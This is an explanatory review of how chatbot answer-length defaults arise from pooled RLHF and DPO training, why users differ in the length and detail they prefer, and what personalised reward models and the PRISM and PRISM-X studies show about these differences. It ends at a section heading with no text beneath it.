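# Individual differences in preferred answer length and detail, and personalised reward models

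## How a chatbot's usual answer length is set, and what it means for users to differ

When a user asks an ordinary question without specifying a length, the reply from a chatbot built on a large language model tends to fall within a usual range of lengths. Much of this tendency comes from training on human judgements. People compare pairs of replies, developers fit a scoring model (the reward model) to their choices, and further training makes the chatbot more likely to produce replies that score well. Most developers pool everyone's choices when fitting the reward model. A personalised reward model also takes information about the user as an input, so the same reply can score differently for different people. For answer length, the case for building one depends on whether people differ in how much text and detail they want, and whether those differences last long enough for a model to learn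 them.

Suppose someone asks whether it is safe to eat cooked rice that stood on the counter overnight. A good forty-word reply might be: "No. Throw it away. Cooked rice left at room temperature overnight can grow bacteria whose toxin survives reheating, so frying or microwaving it will not make it safe. Next time, put it in the fridge within an hour of cooking." A good reply of about 300 words would start with the same answer, then name the bacterium (*Bacillus cereus*), explain that its spores survive boiling and multiply as the rice cools, list the symptoms, and describe how to chill, store and reheat the next batch. Someone holding the pan at breakfast probably wants the short reply, while someone who runs a café kitchen, or who ate a bowl of the rice an hour ago, may want the long one. The same person could also want different lengths at different times.

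### Length, detail, explanation and hedging

Length is a count of words, characters or tokens (the word fragments in which a language model reads and writes). Detail is how much relevant information and explanation a reply contains, and how many relevant examples. Explanation is the part of detail that gives reasons. It needs its own term because a reply can contain many facts without giving any reasons. Hedging is wording that qualifies a claim or signals uncertainty, including caveats and disclaimers.

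The short reply about rice uses more than half its words to explain why reheating will not help. Another forty-word reply could leave out the explanation and give more practical detail: "No. Throw it away. Cool cooked rice within an hour, in a shallow dish, then keep it in the fridge at 5°C or below, eat it within a day, and reheat it once only, until it is steaming hot throughout." A third could use the words for qualifications: "Probably not, though it depends on how warm your kitchen was. Rice left out overnight can sometimes cause food poisoning, and it may look and smell fine, so I would suggest throwing it away if you are at all unsure." Someone who complains that a chatbot's answers are too long may be tired of the hedges, and would be no happier with a shorter reply made up of them.

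Datasets often blur these properties. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) presents a dataset from the chip-maker NVIDIA of more than 40,000 comparisons of chatbot replies. Under its guidelines, raters scored each reply on a five-point scale from succinct to verbose, relative to what the prompt called for, so two replies of the same length can get opposite scores. The top score covers replies that are long because of repetition as well as those that are long because of "rich and insightful detail". A preference for replies with high verbosity scores could therefore be a preference for length or for detail, and we can't tell which from the score alone.

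The effects of length, specificity and hedging can be separated statistically. In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 people compared replies from four models, and an automated grader scored how specific each model's replies were and how far they committed to a position instead of hedging. In people's first choices, each extra 100 characters of reply was associated with 1.57 times the odds of being picked. With length held constant, one more point of specificity on a ten-point scale was associated with a preference rating about 4.9 points higher on a 100-point scale. Commitment made no detectable difference to the ratings and only a small difference to which model people ranked first. Because these results are averages across participants, the null result for hedging in the ratings could mean that nobody cared about it, or that half the participants liked it and half strongly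 disliked it.

### From comparisons to a default

Developers typically use human choices to train a chatbot through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) describe in three phases in *Direct Preference Optimization*. Developers first train the model on examples of good replies, which presumably already gives it some habitual length. Next, the model writes two replies to each of many prompts, people choose the one they prefer, and developers fit the reward model to those choices. In the last phase, the chatbot replies to prompts and an algorithm adjusts it to raise its reward, while a penalty limits how far it drifts from its starting point.

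For HelpSteer3-Preference, three to five people judged each pair of replies on a scale that ran from one reply being "much better" to the other being "much better", with an extra option for rejecting both. Wang and colleagues kept the three judgements that agreed most closely. If even those lay more than two points apart, they discarded the pair, reasoning that the task was "overly subjective" or that raters had missed something. This filtering is sensible for building one common standard, but it would also remove lasting differences between readers who prefer terse answers and readers who prefer thorough ones. Because of the filtering, the very high agreement in the released data (a weighted kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect) cannot show how much people agreed originally.

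The reward model itself is usually a language model with a final layer that outputs a single number. Developers connect that number to choices through the Bradley–Terry formula. For a prompt *x* and two replies *A* and *B* with rewards *r*(*x*, *A*) and *r*(*x*, *B*), the probability that a person prefers *A* is

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

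The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. If two replies have equal rewards, each has an even chance of being chosen. A reply whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance, and one whose reward is higher by 2 has an 88% chance. Only the difference between the rewards matters. Fitting the model means adjusting its parameters to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. The 1.57-fold odds in PRISM-X amount to about 0.45 units of reward per 100 characters, so if two replies differ only in length, the one that is 100 characters longer is chosen about 61% of the time.

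The formula has a place for the prompt and for the replies, and none for the person choosing. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, note that a single shared reward model therefore assumes a universal preference and, where people conflict, leans towards the majority. (What that compromise costs people on either side is a matter for the next section.)

A mild preference among raters can become a strong habit in the chatbot during the last phase of training, which rewards preferred replies but applies a penalty of strength β for drifting from the earlier model. At the exact optimum, the trained model gives each reply a probability proportional to its old probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, where r is the reply's reward. If β is 0.1, a reward advantage of 0.45 for the longer of two replies multiplies its odds against the shorter one by about 90. Training may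 not reach that optimum, and the same formula amplifies every other difference in reward, but a small β and a small advantage for length are enough to change the default length substantially.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) reaches the same goal without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues turned the optimum just described inside out: if reward determines the best chatbot, then a chatbot determines the reward under which it would be best. That implied reward is β times the logarithm of how much more probable the chatbot makes a reply than the starting model did, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The prompt term cancels when one reply's reward is subtracted from the other's. So developers can put the chatbot's own probabilities straight into the Bradley–Terry formula and train on the recorded choices directly, raising the probability of chosen replies relative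 to rejected ones, with larger adjustments where the model has the order wrong. DPO changes the machinery and leaves the assumption alone. Trained on pooled choices, it still serves one preference, which now sits inside the chatbot instead of in a separate scorer. (A per-user variant exists, and comes later with the other personalised methods.)

Both routes tend to lengthen replies. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects earlier findings that longer replies are over-represented among the chosen ones in preference datasets and that RLHF amplifies a slight skew towards length. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), DPO updates favour verbosity whenever the chosen replies are systematically longer. In PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues fine-tuned models on data from a study whose models were instructed to stay under 50 words. The fine-tuned models' first replies were still longer,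 averaging 355 characters against 306 for the model they started from.

Lengthening is common but not inevitable. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), ordinary reinforcement learning doubled the average reply length of an open model, Qwen3-8B, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens on a benchmark of chat prompts. A method that rescales the reward to discourage padding kept the average at 1,178 tokens, while the benchmark score rose from 77.2 to 92.8. Corrections for length can also go too far. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested reward models on concise and padded versions of correct solutions to school mathematics problems. An older model scored the padded versions higher, while some state-of-the-art models scored them lower. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites work in which balancing the data by length more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where raters wanted the longer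 reply. The default length thus depends partly on what raters liked and partly on how far developers decided to trust them on length.

### What "users differ" claims

If 100 people each judge the two rice replies once and 50 pick the long one, half of them may reliably like long replies and half short ones. It could just as easily be that nobody cares much and everyone chose almost at random. Saying that users differ *systematically* means that the first explanation is at least partly right, and a single round of choices cannot test that.

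To make the claim precise, take a person's lean towards the longer reply on some occasion and split it into parts:

$$\text{lean} = \text{overall average} + \text{person} + \text{task} + \text{person in that task} + \text{noise}.$$

The person part is a general taste for longer or shorter answers, whatever the request. The task part is the preference nearly everyone shares for a given request, such as a long reply for a travel itinerary and a short one for a currency conversion. The person-in-task part is the stable preference that remains after removing the other two. For example, a programmer may want code without commentary but every detail about an odd blood test result. Noise is the variation that appears when the same person faces the same choice again, due to mood, fatigue or a near-tie between the replies.

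Personalisation can learn only from the person part and the person-in-task part, since noise is unpredictable and a pooled reward model can already learn the task part from the prompt, without any information about the user. A pooled model may even learn a little of the two personal parts, because, as Kirk and colleagues point out, people with different preferences tend to ask different things, and a model can learn to match its style to the kind of question.

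The closest thing to a full breakdown of these parts comes from survey answers. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) analysed about 2,000 people who answered the same questions twice, typically four weeks apart. After subtracting the average answer to each question, it attributed 6.4% of the remaining variance to a person's general tendency across questions, 54.8% to how that person answers the particular question, and 38.8% to noise. If choices between chatbot replies followed this pattern, a single "prefers short answers" label would capture very little, and a useful system would have to know what a person wants for each kind of request. A written description of the person might not supply that. A language model given such a description recovered about a tenth of the question-specific part, whereas the person's own earlier answer to the same question recovered 58%. However, these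 percentages should not be applied to answer length, because the survey questions covered many different topics and there was little reason for one person to answer high on most of them, while liking long replies is one disposition that could affect many choices.

Few studies have directly measured the noise in people's judgements of chatbot replies. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people came back after three days and judged identical pairs of replies without seeing their earlier choices. Over 75 comparisons they preferred the same side 68.0% of the time, and they were less consistent where they had first called a reply only "slightly better". If one ignores ties and treats the two sessions as independent, self-agreement of 68% means that even a perfect model of a person could match at most about 80% of their recorded choices. Ten people are too few to make that figure precise,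 but it does suggest that a model should not be expected to reach 100%. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found similar inconsistency with more data. In PRISM, the 2023 dataset behind PRISM-X, and in a second dataset, typical raters routinely scored similar prompt-and-reply pairs 15 or more points apart. Because those pairs were not identical, some of the gap may be a real reaction to the difference between them.

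### What data would separate the parts

Asking people twice is what separates lasting disagreement from noise, and *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) gives an exact formula for it. Take one pair of replies. Let *D*<sub>diff</sub> be the probability that two different people disagree about it, and *D*<sub>same</sub> the probability that one person, asked twice, gives two different answers. Count a choice of the long reply as +1 and of the short one as −1, and let τ be the variance, across people, of each person's own average choice. Then

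$$D_{\text{diff}} - D_{\text{same}} = \frac{\tau}{2}.$$

If half of the 100 people in the rice example pick the long reply nine times in ten and the other half pick it one time in ten, two different people disagree 50% of the time, but one person asked twice gives different answers only 18% of the time. The 32-point gap comes entirely from lasting differences between people. If everyone tosses a coin, both figures are 50% and there is no gap. Psychologists who study taste have long used the same comparison. In *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces*, people's ratings of how dominant strangers looked correlated 0.62 with their own earlier ratings and only 0.37 with other people's, so personal taste could play a large part. For ratings of gender, the correlations were 0.87 and 0.79, so it could play very little.

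Repeated judgments of one pair still can't separate a person's general preference from their preference in that particular task. That requires the same identified people to choose across several tasks. The best design is fully crossed, in which everyone judges the same pairs, on the same range of tasks, more than once. *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation* used this design for pictures, with two sessions and separate estimates for judges, images, time and their combinations. In a study of answer length, the replies in a pair should also differ in length but not in detail or hedging, or a lasting preference for detail will be mistaken for a preference for length.

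Public datasets fall short of this in different ways. *MixDPO* (2026) observes that the widely used comparisons that the AI company Anthropic released in 2022 lack the records on individual raters needed to study differences between them. PRISM and the newer Community Alignment, which has 3,196 raters, do include such records. PRISM-X also has the same identified people choose in four domains, from unguided chat to emotional wellbeing. But each participant wrote their own prompts, so no two people judged the same replies, and nobody judged the same replies again on another day. The dataset's closest equivalent to a repeat judgement comes from a single sitting, in which the model a person rated highest was also the one they ranked first 68.8% of the time.

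## What one averaged reward does to people who want different lengths: theory

Suppose a chatbot can answer a question with a long reply or a short one, and the two are equally good in every other way. Of its users, 60% prefer the long reply and 40% prefer the short one. Each user picks the length they prefer 90% of the time. The developers pool everyone's choices and fit one reward model to them.

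The long reply wins 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58 of the comparisons, so the Bradley–Terry formula puts its reward above the short reply's by

$$\ln\frac{0.58}{0.42} \approx 0.32.$$

The pooled reward slightly favours long replies, but no user has such a weak preference. Someone who picks the long reply nine times in ten has a personal reward gap of ln 9, about 2.2, in favour of long replies, and members of the other group have an equally large gap in favour of short ones.

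At this stage the minority's choices still have some influence, because the 58 to 42 split matches the votes. They have much less after the last phase of training, which multiplies the odds of a long reply by $e^{0.32/\beta}$, where β is the strength of the drift penalty. If the starting model writes long and short replies equally often and β is 1, the trained chatbot writes long ones 58% of the time, in proportion to the votes. If β is 0.1, the multiplier is about 25 and the chatbot writes long replies about 96% of the time. Two-fifths of its users then get the kind of reply they prefer only 4% of the time. Direct preference optimisation gives the same result.

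### Different populations behind the same 58%

Now suppose that every user is nearly indifferent and picks the long reply 58% of the time. The fitted gap is again 0.32 and the trained chatbot again writes long replies 96% of the time, but here hardly anyone minds. As in the rice example, we cannot distinguish this population from the divided one using a single round of anonymous choices, but we could by asking everyone twice.

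A more troubling case also produces the same figure. Let 80% of users pick the long reply 72% of the time, while the other 20% pick it only 1% of the time. The pooled rate is still 0.58 after rounding. But the majority's personal gap is only about 0.9 in favour of long, and the minority's is about 4.6 in favour of short, so the average gap across all users favours the *short* reply by about 0.16. Pooled training pushes the chatbot towards long replies anyway. (This treats consistency as a measure of how much people care, which the Bradley–Terry formula assumes and which may not hold. Someone can be very consistent about something trivial.)

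Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, work out how much average utility such cases can cost. They define a training method's distortion as the worst-case ratio between the best achievable average utility and the average utility that the method delivers. Each user's utility for a reply lies between 0 and 1, and a number *s* sets how sharply people choose: it is the log-odds of picking a reply worth 1 over a reply worth 0. If every user contributes one comparison and there are many possible replies, no method can guarantee a distortion below

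$$\frac{s}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-s}}{1-e^{-s}}.$$

The proof uses a small group that strongly prefers one reply and a large group that mildly prefers all the others, with sizes chosen so that every comparison splits evenly. If the strongest preference anyone has is to choose one reply over another nine times in ten, *s* is ln 9 and the bound is about 1.37. Without a drift penalty, pooled reward training does no worse than the square of that bound, about 1.89.

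This reassurance does not hold once the drift penalty is applied. Gölz and colleagues construct cases in which the distortion of pooled training grows exponentially with *s*. In these cases, the reward model fits the pairs that raters compared often and is less accurate on rare ones, and the penalty then confines the chatbot to replies from a rare pair. An alternative called Nash learning looks for a mix of replies that no permitted rival mix would beat on average. It meets the 1.37 bound with or without the penalty, but it would not help the short-reply users in the 60/40 example, because long replies beat short ones by 58 to 42 and Nash learning therefore favours long replies too. These are all worst cases, and they don't show how large the loss is for any real disagreement about length.

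### When averaging gives a compromise and when the majority wins

Real replies can be any length, so a compromise between the two groups is possible. Suppose the 60% have an ideal length of 400 words and the 40% an ideal of 50. If dissatisfaction grows with the square of the distance from a person's ideal, the single length that minimises the total is the mean, 0.6 × 400 + 0.4 × 50 = 260 words, which is neither group's ideal. If dissatisfaction grows in proportion to the distance, the best single length is the median, 400 words. Between 50 and 400 words, each added word pleases each person in the majority as much as it annoys each person in the minority, so total dissatisfaction keeps falling until the length reaches 400.

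A reward model fitted to choices does not directly minimise either of these losses, but the length it ranks first still depends on how people's dissatisfaction grows with distance from their preferred length. Suppose raters compare replies of 50, 260 and 400 words, and each person's reward is scaled so that they choose the one they prefer between 50 and 400 words nine times in ten. If dissatisfaction is proportional to distance, the 400-word reply beats the 260-word one in 54% of pooled comparisons, so the majority's preferred length ranks first. If dissatisfaction grows with the square of distance, the 260-word reply beats the 400-word one in 57% of comparisons and also beats the 50-word one, so the compromise ranks first. In both cases the 400-word reply beats the 50-word one in 58% of comparisons, so data on those two lengths alone would not show which ranking to expect.

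Pooled training can also rank a compromise first when its average value is the lowest. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with short, medium and long summaries and three equally common types of user. The first type values the long summary at 4, the medium one at 1 and the short one at 0. The second values the short summary at 4, the medium one at 1 and the long one at 0. The third values the medium summary at 1 and the others at 0. The short and long summaries each average 1.33 and the medium one averages 1, yet pooled training ranks the medium one first. Shirali and colleagues call this "mediocrity promotion". On these numbers, the medium summary wins only 50.3% of its comparisons with either of the others. It wins because large differences in value raise the probability of choosing a summary only a little more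 than small ones do. Users who value the long summary 3 units above the medium one choose it 95% of the time, while the other two types, who value the medium one 1 unit above the long one, choose the medium one 73% of the time.

### Hidden context and the Borda count

These examples are instances of a general result. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the reward model's input. The rater's identity is one example. Others are the day of the week and the criterion that the rater had in mind. They prove that a Bradley–Terry reward fitted to such data ranks replies by their Borda count, after a voting rule from the eighteenth century. For a reply *a* from a set $\mathcal{A}$ of possible replies, this is

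$$\mathrm{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b\in\mathcal{A}} P(a \succ b),$$

the average probability that a randomly chosen rater prefers *a* to a randomly chosen alternative.

The count measures how often a reply wins, but largely leaves out how much the win matters to anyone. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate this with an assistant that helps school students apply to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and slightly prefer replies that leave out Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. A few users need that information badly. Training on the pooled preferences removes it, which helps most users a little and harms those few a lot. The same can happen with an extra paragraph in a long reply, which may be the only useful part for some readers even though most consider it padding.

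Raters also have a reason to exaggerate. If the users who prefer short replies in the 60/40 example picked the short reply every time instead of nine times in ten, the pooled rate of choosing the long reply would fall from 0.58 to 0.54, and the trained chatbot would write long replies about 83% of the time instead of 96%.

The ranking also depends on the alternatives. In another of Shirali and colleagues' examples, two types of user disagree about two replies, and both types find a third reply middling. Raising the third reply's share of the sampled drafts from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two, even with unlimited data. By the same logic, the preferred length can depend on which lengths the model wrote when developers collected the comparisons. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) adds a familiar failure from voting theory, in which the Borda count fails to choose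 an option that would beat every other option head to head. It also reports Dai and Fleisig's caution about the analogy with voting, which is that elections have a fixed list of candidates, whereas a chatbot can write a reply that nobody has voted on.

Anonymous comparisons lack the information needed to fix this, so better fitting doesn't help. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover even the *order* of replies by average utility from such comparisons, however many there are. A little information about raters helps a good deal. Shirali and colleagues derive an approximate correction to direct preference optimisation that needs only a second comparison by the same person for each one in the data, and that person can remain anonymous.

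Anonymous data can sometimes reveal that people disagree, once there are more than two kinds of reply, because a mixture of people who each follow the Bradley–Terry formula generally doesn't fit a single Bradley–Terry model. Siththaranjan and colleagues used this fact with a reward model that outputs a range of possible scores for each reply. They trained it on comparisons judged for helpfulness, on others judged for harmlessness, and on the two sets mixed together, with no labels showing which criterion applied. The share of variation in scores that the replies themselves explained was 0.89 and 0.77 on the separate sets and 0.53 on the mixture. A developer could look for disagreements about length in the same way, but would not learn which users want short replies.

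### Serving the worst-off group

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) measures how far the pooled reward is from each group's own. The best pooled fit reproduces the average of the groups' choice rates, weighted by group size. With two groups, its error for either one is therefore the other group's share multiplied by the difference between their choice rates. In the 60/40 example the choice rates are 80 points apart, so the pooled rate is wrong by 0.6 × 80 = 48 points for short-reply users and by 0.4 × 80 = 32 points for long-reply users. From this the paper derives a lower bound on how much worse the trained chatbot is for a group than one trained for that group alone. The bound rises as the group gets smaller and its tastes more distinctive. The paper calls this an impossibility result, which sounds stronger than it is, since one reward obviously can't equal two different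 ones. The result is useful because it shows what determines the size of the gap.

They propose first sorting raters into groups. An algorithm assigns each person to whichever of several reward models best explains their choices, refits the models and repeats. Training then maximises the reward of whichever group is currently worst off. In the 60/40 example, this max-min rule oddly returns the chatbot to where it started, writing each kind of reply half the time, because both groups care equally. Short-reply users get the kind they prefer 50% of the time instead of 4%. Averaged across all users, the chance that a person would pick the kind of reply they got falls from about 57% to 50%.

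Chakraborty and colleagues first tested the idea by having GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, write film reviews. Of the simulated users, 80% preferred positive reviews and 20% preferred concise ones. Pooled training produced positive reviews that were longer than the minority wanted, while max-min training produced reviews that were positive and short. But a review can easily be both positive and short, so the test left out the hard case, where pleasing one group means displeasing the other.

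In a larger and more relevant test, GPT-4 played raters who wanted replies either "concise and to the point" or "very informative", a contrast that mixes length with detail. When the two groups were equally large, the pooled model beat the untrained one 54% of the time by either group's standard. When concise raters outnumbered informative ones ten to one, the win rate stayed at 54% for the concise group and fell to 46% for the informative group. Max-min training scored 54.5% and 56% respectively. With only 50 test prompts, its small lead over the evenly mixed model could easily be chance. The fall for the outnumbered group is a little more convincing, because it recurred with two other pairs of simulated tastes.

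Shirali and colleagues raise a more basic objection to the max-min rule. Choices reveal only the differences between a person's rewards, so adding a constant to all of one group's rewards changes nothing observable, but it can change which group counts as worst off. If we add 5 to every reward of the long-reply users, the short-reply users are worst off whatever the chatbot writes, so the max-min rule always favours short replies. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under weak conditions, only weighted sums of the groups' rewards avoid this problem, and they recommend the plain average. Max-min could still work if it compared each group's improvement over the starting model, which cancels the constant, but using that baseline is a decision about fairness that the choice data can't settle.

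In the 60/40 example, a plain average of users' personal rewards doesn't help those who want short replies either. It favours long replies by 0.2 × 2.2 = 0.44, more than the 0.32 that pooling produces. Training on it with β at 0.1 would give long replies almost 99% of the time. So part of the apparent defect of pooled rewards comes from having one default for everybody.

### When guessing a user's type pays

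A personalised system can avoid that price if it guesses well. Suppose it guesses whether each user prefers long or short replies, and is right with probability *q*. A user whose type it guesses correctly would pick the reply they got 90% of the time, and a user whose type it gets wrong would pick it 10% of the time. The share of choices it satisfies is

$$0.9q + 0.1(1-q) = 0.1 + 0.8q.$$

An always-long shared default has a satisfaction rate of 0.58, so personalising helps only if *q* is above 0.6, the accuracy of guessing "long" for everyone. A system that is right 70% of the time gains 8 percentage points over the default, and a perfect one gains 32. When people have judged models fitted to them individually, the measured gain has been small, as a later section reports.

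More generally, if people pick the kind they prefer with probability *a* and the majority's share is *m*, the gain is (2*a* − 1)(*q* − *m*). One earlier choice between two replies that differ only in length correctly indicates the user's type with probability *a*, so after that choice *q* = *a*. In the 60/40 example, *q* is then 0.9 and the system satisfies 82% of choices. If people were only 60% consistent, acting on one choice would gain nothing. A system that keeps the default until the evidence makes the other type more likely than not does no worse on average than the default, as long as its estimates are sound.

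Real systems may fall well short of this. In *Using Context Is Not Enough*, Wang and colleagues studied reward models that take a user's past comparisons as part of the prompt. When they swapped the chosen and rejected labels in those comparisons, 86% of the predictions that had been correct stayed the same. Such a model would usually make the same prediction for a long-reply user and a short-reply user who had judged the same pairs. In *Swap-Guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kim and Kim (2026) studied a method based on user embeddings (a short list of learned numbers for each user). They found that when each user had supplied little data, the method could start ignoring the embeddings and become an ordinary pooled model, with no gain over the default.

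Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, go further and argue that binary choices alone can't be enough for a model that adapts to new users from examples in its prompt. They prove that predictions for some users stay wrong even with unlimited examples. But the proof covers a single-layer network that applies a fixed linear rule to a summary of the user's choices. A standard Bradley–Terry fit to enough varied choices by one person would recover that person's rewards up to a constant, so the limit seems to lie more in the network than in the data. Their remedy, recording how quickly people choose, might also help to distinguish a minority that cares a great deal from one that hardly minds, because fast choices tend to signal strong preferences.

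### When averaging costs little

The formula for the gain also gives the most that perfect knowledge of users' types could add to a majority default, (2*a* − 1)(1 − *m*). In percentage points of satisfied choices, that is:

| How often people pick the kind they prefer | Majority of 60% | Majority of 80% | Majority of 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 32 | 16 | 4 |
| 80% | 24 | 12 | 3 |
| 60% | 8 | 4 | 1 |

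The middle row roughly matches the consistency implied by the ten people in the previous section who judged the same pairs twice. If many recorded choices reflect no real preference, as some researchers argue, the bottom row may be more accurate. Averaging then does little harm, because there is little to personalise. The right-hand column may understate the harm, since the table counts every unsatisfied choice equally and a 5% minority may care very much.

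Siththaranjan and colleagues give a condition under which the pooled reward at least ranks replies correctly by average utility. Each person's deviations from the average must be independent across replies and have the same distribution for every reply, apart from some unusual distributions. Random inattention might meet this condition, but a taste for length does not, because someone who likes a 400-word reply more than most people do will probably also like a 350-word one more than most. The distribution may also differ between replies, if nearly everybody tolerates a medium reply but people disagree about a very long one. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the ranking can still be correct when it fails, as in the 60/40 example.

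Averaging also does little harm when people's ideals are close together, or when their disagreement comes from differences in the task, which a pooled model can learn from the prompt. With ideals of 220 and 180 words in place of 400 and 50, the squared-loss compromise is 204 words, which is 16 words below one group's ideal and 24 above the other's.

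## What people say they want: surveys and written instructions

The more people's preferred answer lengths differ, the worse a single default length serves them, and the simplest way to find out how much they differ is to ask. A stated preference is what a person says they want, in a survey or a written instruction. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) collected stated preferences about chatbots from 1,500 people born in 75 countries. They recruited the participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. In November and December 2023, the participants completed a survey, then talked to chatbots and rated the replies.

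In one part of the survey, participants moved sliders to show how far they agreed with statements such as "It is important that an AI language model produces factual and informative responses". The software recorded each position as a number from 0 to 100, hidden from participants. The attributes Kirk and colleagues discuss are factuality, fluency, helpfulness, safety, creativity, diversity and fit with the user's values. Length is not among them. The quoted statement comes closest to covering detail, but someone who wants one correct sentence and someone who wants the full background could both agree with it strongly.

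Most participants agreed that factuality, fluency and helpfulness were important, with averages between 86 and 89 and little spread. They disagreed much more about whether a chatbot should reflect their values (average 54, standard deviation 26). People who agree that a quality matters may still want different amounts of it. For example, two people who both rate helpfulness at 90 may disagree about whether a helpful answer has 40 words or 300.

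After each conversation, participants rated how well their favourite model had done on the same attributes, and how much each attribute had mattered to their choice. The two sets of ratings correlated strongly with each other, except for safety, but only weakly with the survey answers. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the conversations, the models or the task design could be responsible. The cause may also be partly statistical, because there is little variation to correlate when nearly everyone answers near the top of a scale, and the later ratings bunched even closer to 100. A person can also care a great deal about factuality in general and still choose on style if all the replies on offer were accurate. The weak correlation therefore doesn't show that people misreport what they want, but it is a reason to separate stated preferences from those people reveal when they rate and choose among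 actual replies. The next section covers the latter, which Kirk and colleagues call contextual preferences.

Participants also wrote two to five sentences telling an AI how to behave. Kirk and colleagues call this text a system string, after the instructions that developers place ahead of a conversation. The question invited people to describe the character they wanted, any content they didn't want to see, and how the AI's behaviour should change between contexts such as professional help and storytelling. Factuality, professionalism, humanness and harmlessness were common themes. The question did not mention length, so people who asked for brevity probably cared about it, though others may have cared too and not thought to mention it.

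### The same people two years later

PRISM-X brought back 530 of these people in September 2025. By then, the share who used language models daily had risen from 5.3% to 32.3%, and the share who had never used one had fallen from 19.4% to 2.1%. About a fifth of them had therefore written their original instructions without ever having used a language model.

After trying four models, each participant reread their 2023 system string. Kirk and colleagues report that 92% (488 people) agreed or strongly agreed that it still represented their preferences. Participants could then edit the text to match their preferences, and 46.8% (248 people) changed it, by an average of 121 characters.

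The researchers relied heavily on GPT-5.4, a language model from OpenAI, to find out what the strings were about. It first listed the contrasts in each string, such as warm and human-like against cold and robotic. A second model turned each contrast into a list of numbers, with similar meanings close together, and a clustering algorithm sorted the contrasts into six groups. GPT-5.4 then named each group and defined its two ends, using the ten examples nearest the group's centre. Finally, it placed each participant relative to those ends, because two people can describe the same contrast the opposite way round.

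One of the six resulting axes was whether responses should be brief or expansive. The others were factual honesty, civility, neutrality, content restrictions and human warmth. So length, or something close to it, is one of the things people bring up without being asked.

The axis combines length with style, however. One end is for answers that are short, direct and task-focused, and the other is for answers that are elaborate, conversational and exploratory. A person who wants long technical answers with no small talk fits neither end. Chattiness can vary by itself. In *Personalised Chats with Voice Assistants*, Völkel and Kempf asked people to write their ideal dialogue with a voice assistant in a car, and found that some wrote sociable conversations while others wrote purely functional ones.

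The result also depends on how the researchers grouped the text. They set the clustering algorithm to return six groups. In a separate analysis, GPT-5.4 extracted short topic words from the same strings, and the algorithm sorted them into twenty groups. None was about length alone. Conciseness appeared in two groups, one about reasoning and tone and the other about formality and writing style, while detail shared a group with ease of understanding. Each participant's placement also depends on how GPT-5.4 interpreted a few sentences. If it treated "get to the point" as a request for brevity, a participant who wrote that only because they disliked flattery would be counted as wanting short answers.

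The 92% is weak evidence that preferences about length are stable, because people were judging a whole statement, and most statements contained several wishes. Someone who wrote three sentences about honesty and one about brevity could change their mind about brevity and still agree that the statement represented them. People may also be inclined to endorse their own words when they see them again. The edits suggest that agreement was fairly loose. Only 42 people did not agree, so at least 206 of the 248 who edited their statement had just said that it still represented them.

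The small size of the edits is not much reassurance either, since replacing "concise" with "detailed" changes eight characters at most but reverses the request. GPT-5.4 also sorted the edits by type, but one category covered requests to be concise, to be thorough, to give examples and to take a position, so a rise or fall in that category would not show whether people had come to want shorter or longer answers.

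The totals across participants were stable too. Of the twenty topic groups, only a wish for personalised guidance became significantly more common, rising from 42.2% of participants to 49.8%. But the totals would not change if as many people switched from wanting brevity to wanting detail as switched the other way. A direct test would be to ask the same people, at both dates, how long an answer they wanted to the same request.

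### How people want a system to learn about them

The returning participants also judged six ways in which a chatbot could learn about a user. For each one they rated, from 0 to 100, whether it would make the AI more useful, whether it would leave them in control, and whether they would feel comfortable with it. The three answers correlated so strongly that Kirk and colleagues combined them into one measure of acceptability. Their regression estimates give these averages:

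| What the system would learn from | Kind of method | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions the user wrote | Active | 76 |
| The user's ratings of replies | Active | 73 |
| Full chat history | Passive | 64 |
| Age, gender, education and so on | Passive | 61 |
| Mood, personality or mental health | Passive | 50 |
| Facial expressions or eye movements, through a camera | Passive | 36 |

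The two active methods, in which users deliberately supply the information, averaged about 74, compared with about 52 for the four passive ones. Much of the gap comes from the camera and the psychological profile, which a system hardly needs in order to learn that someone likes short answers. Chat history is a more plausible source, because it records when a user asked for a shorter version or for more explanation. Participants thought chat history would be nearly as useful as ratings (about 71 against 74) but would give them less control (58 against 70).

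These answers concern personalisation in general, and people might feel differently about a system that learned only their preferred length. The participants had also just spent most of an hour rating replies, which may have made that method feel familiar. What people find acceptable in a survey also doesn't always predict what they will do. In *Personalization in Practice*, Wang, Beeghly and colleagues asked people to upload the memories their chatbot had stored about them. They offered a randomly chosen half an extra $0.40, and those people were twice as likely to agree as the rest.

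### Wishes that change with the task

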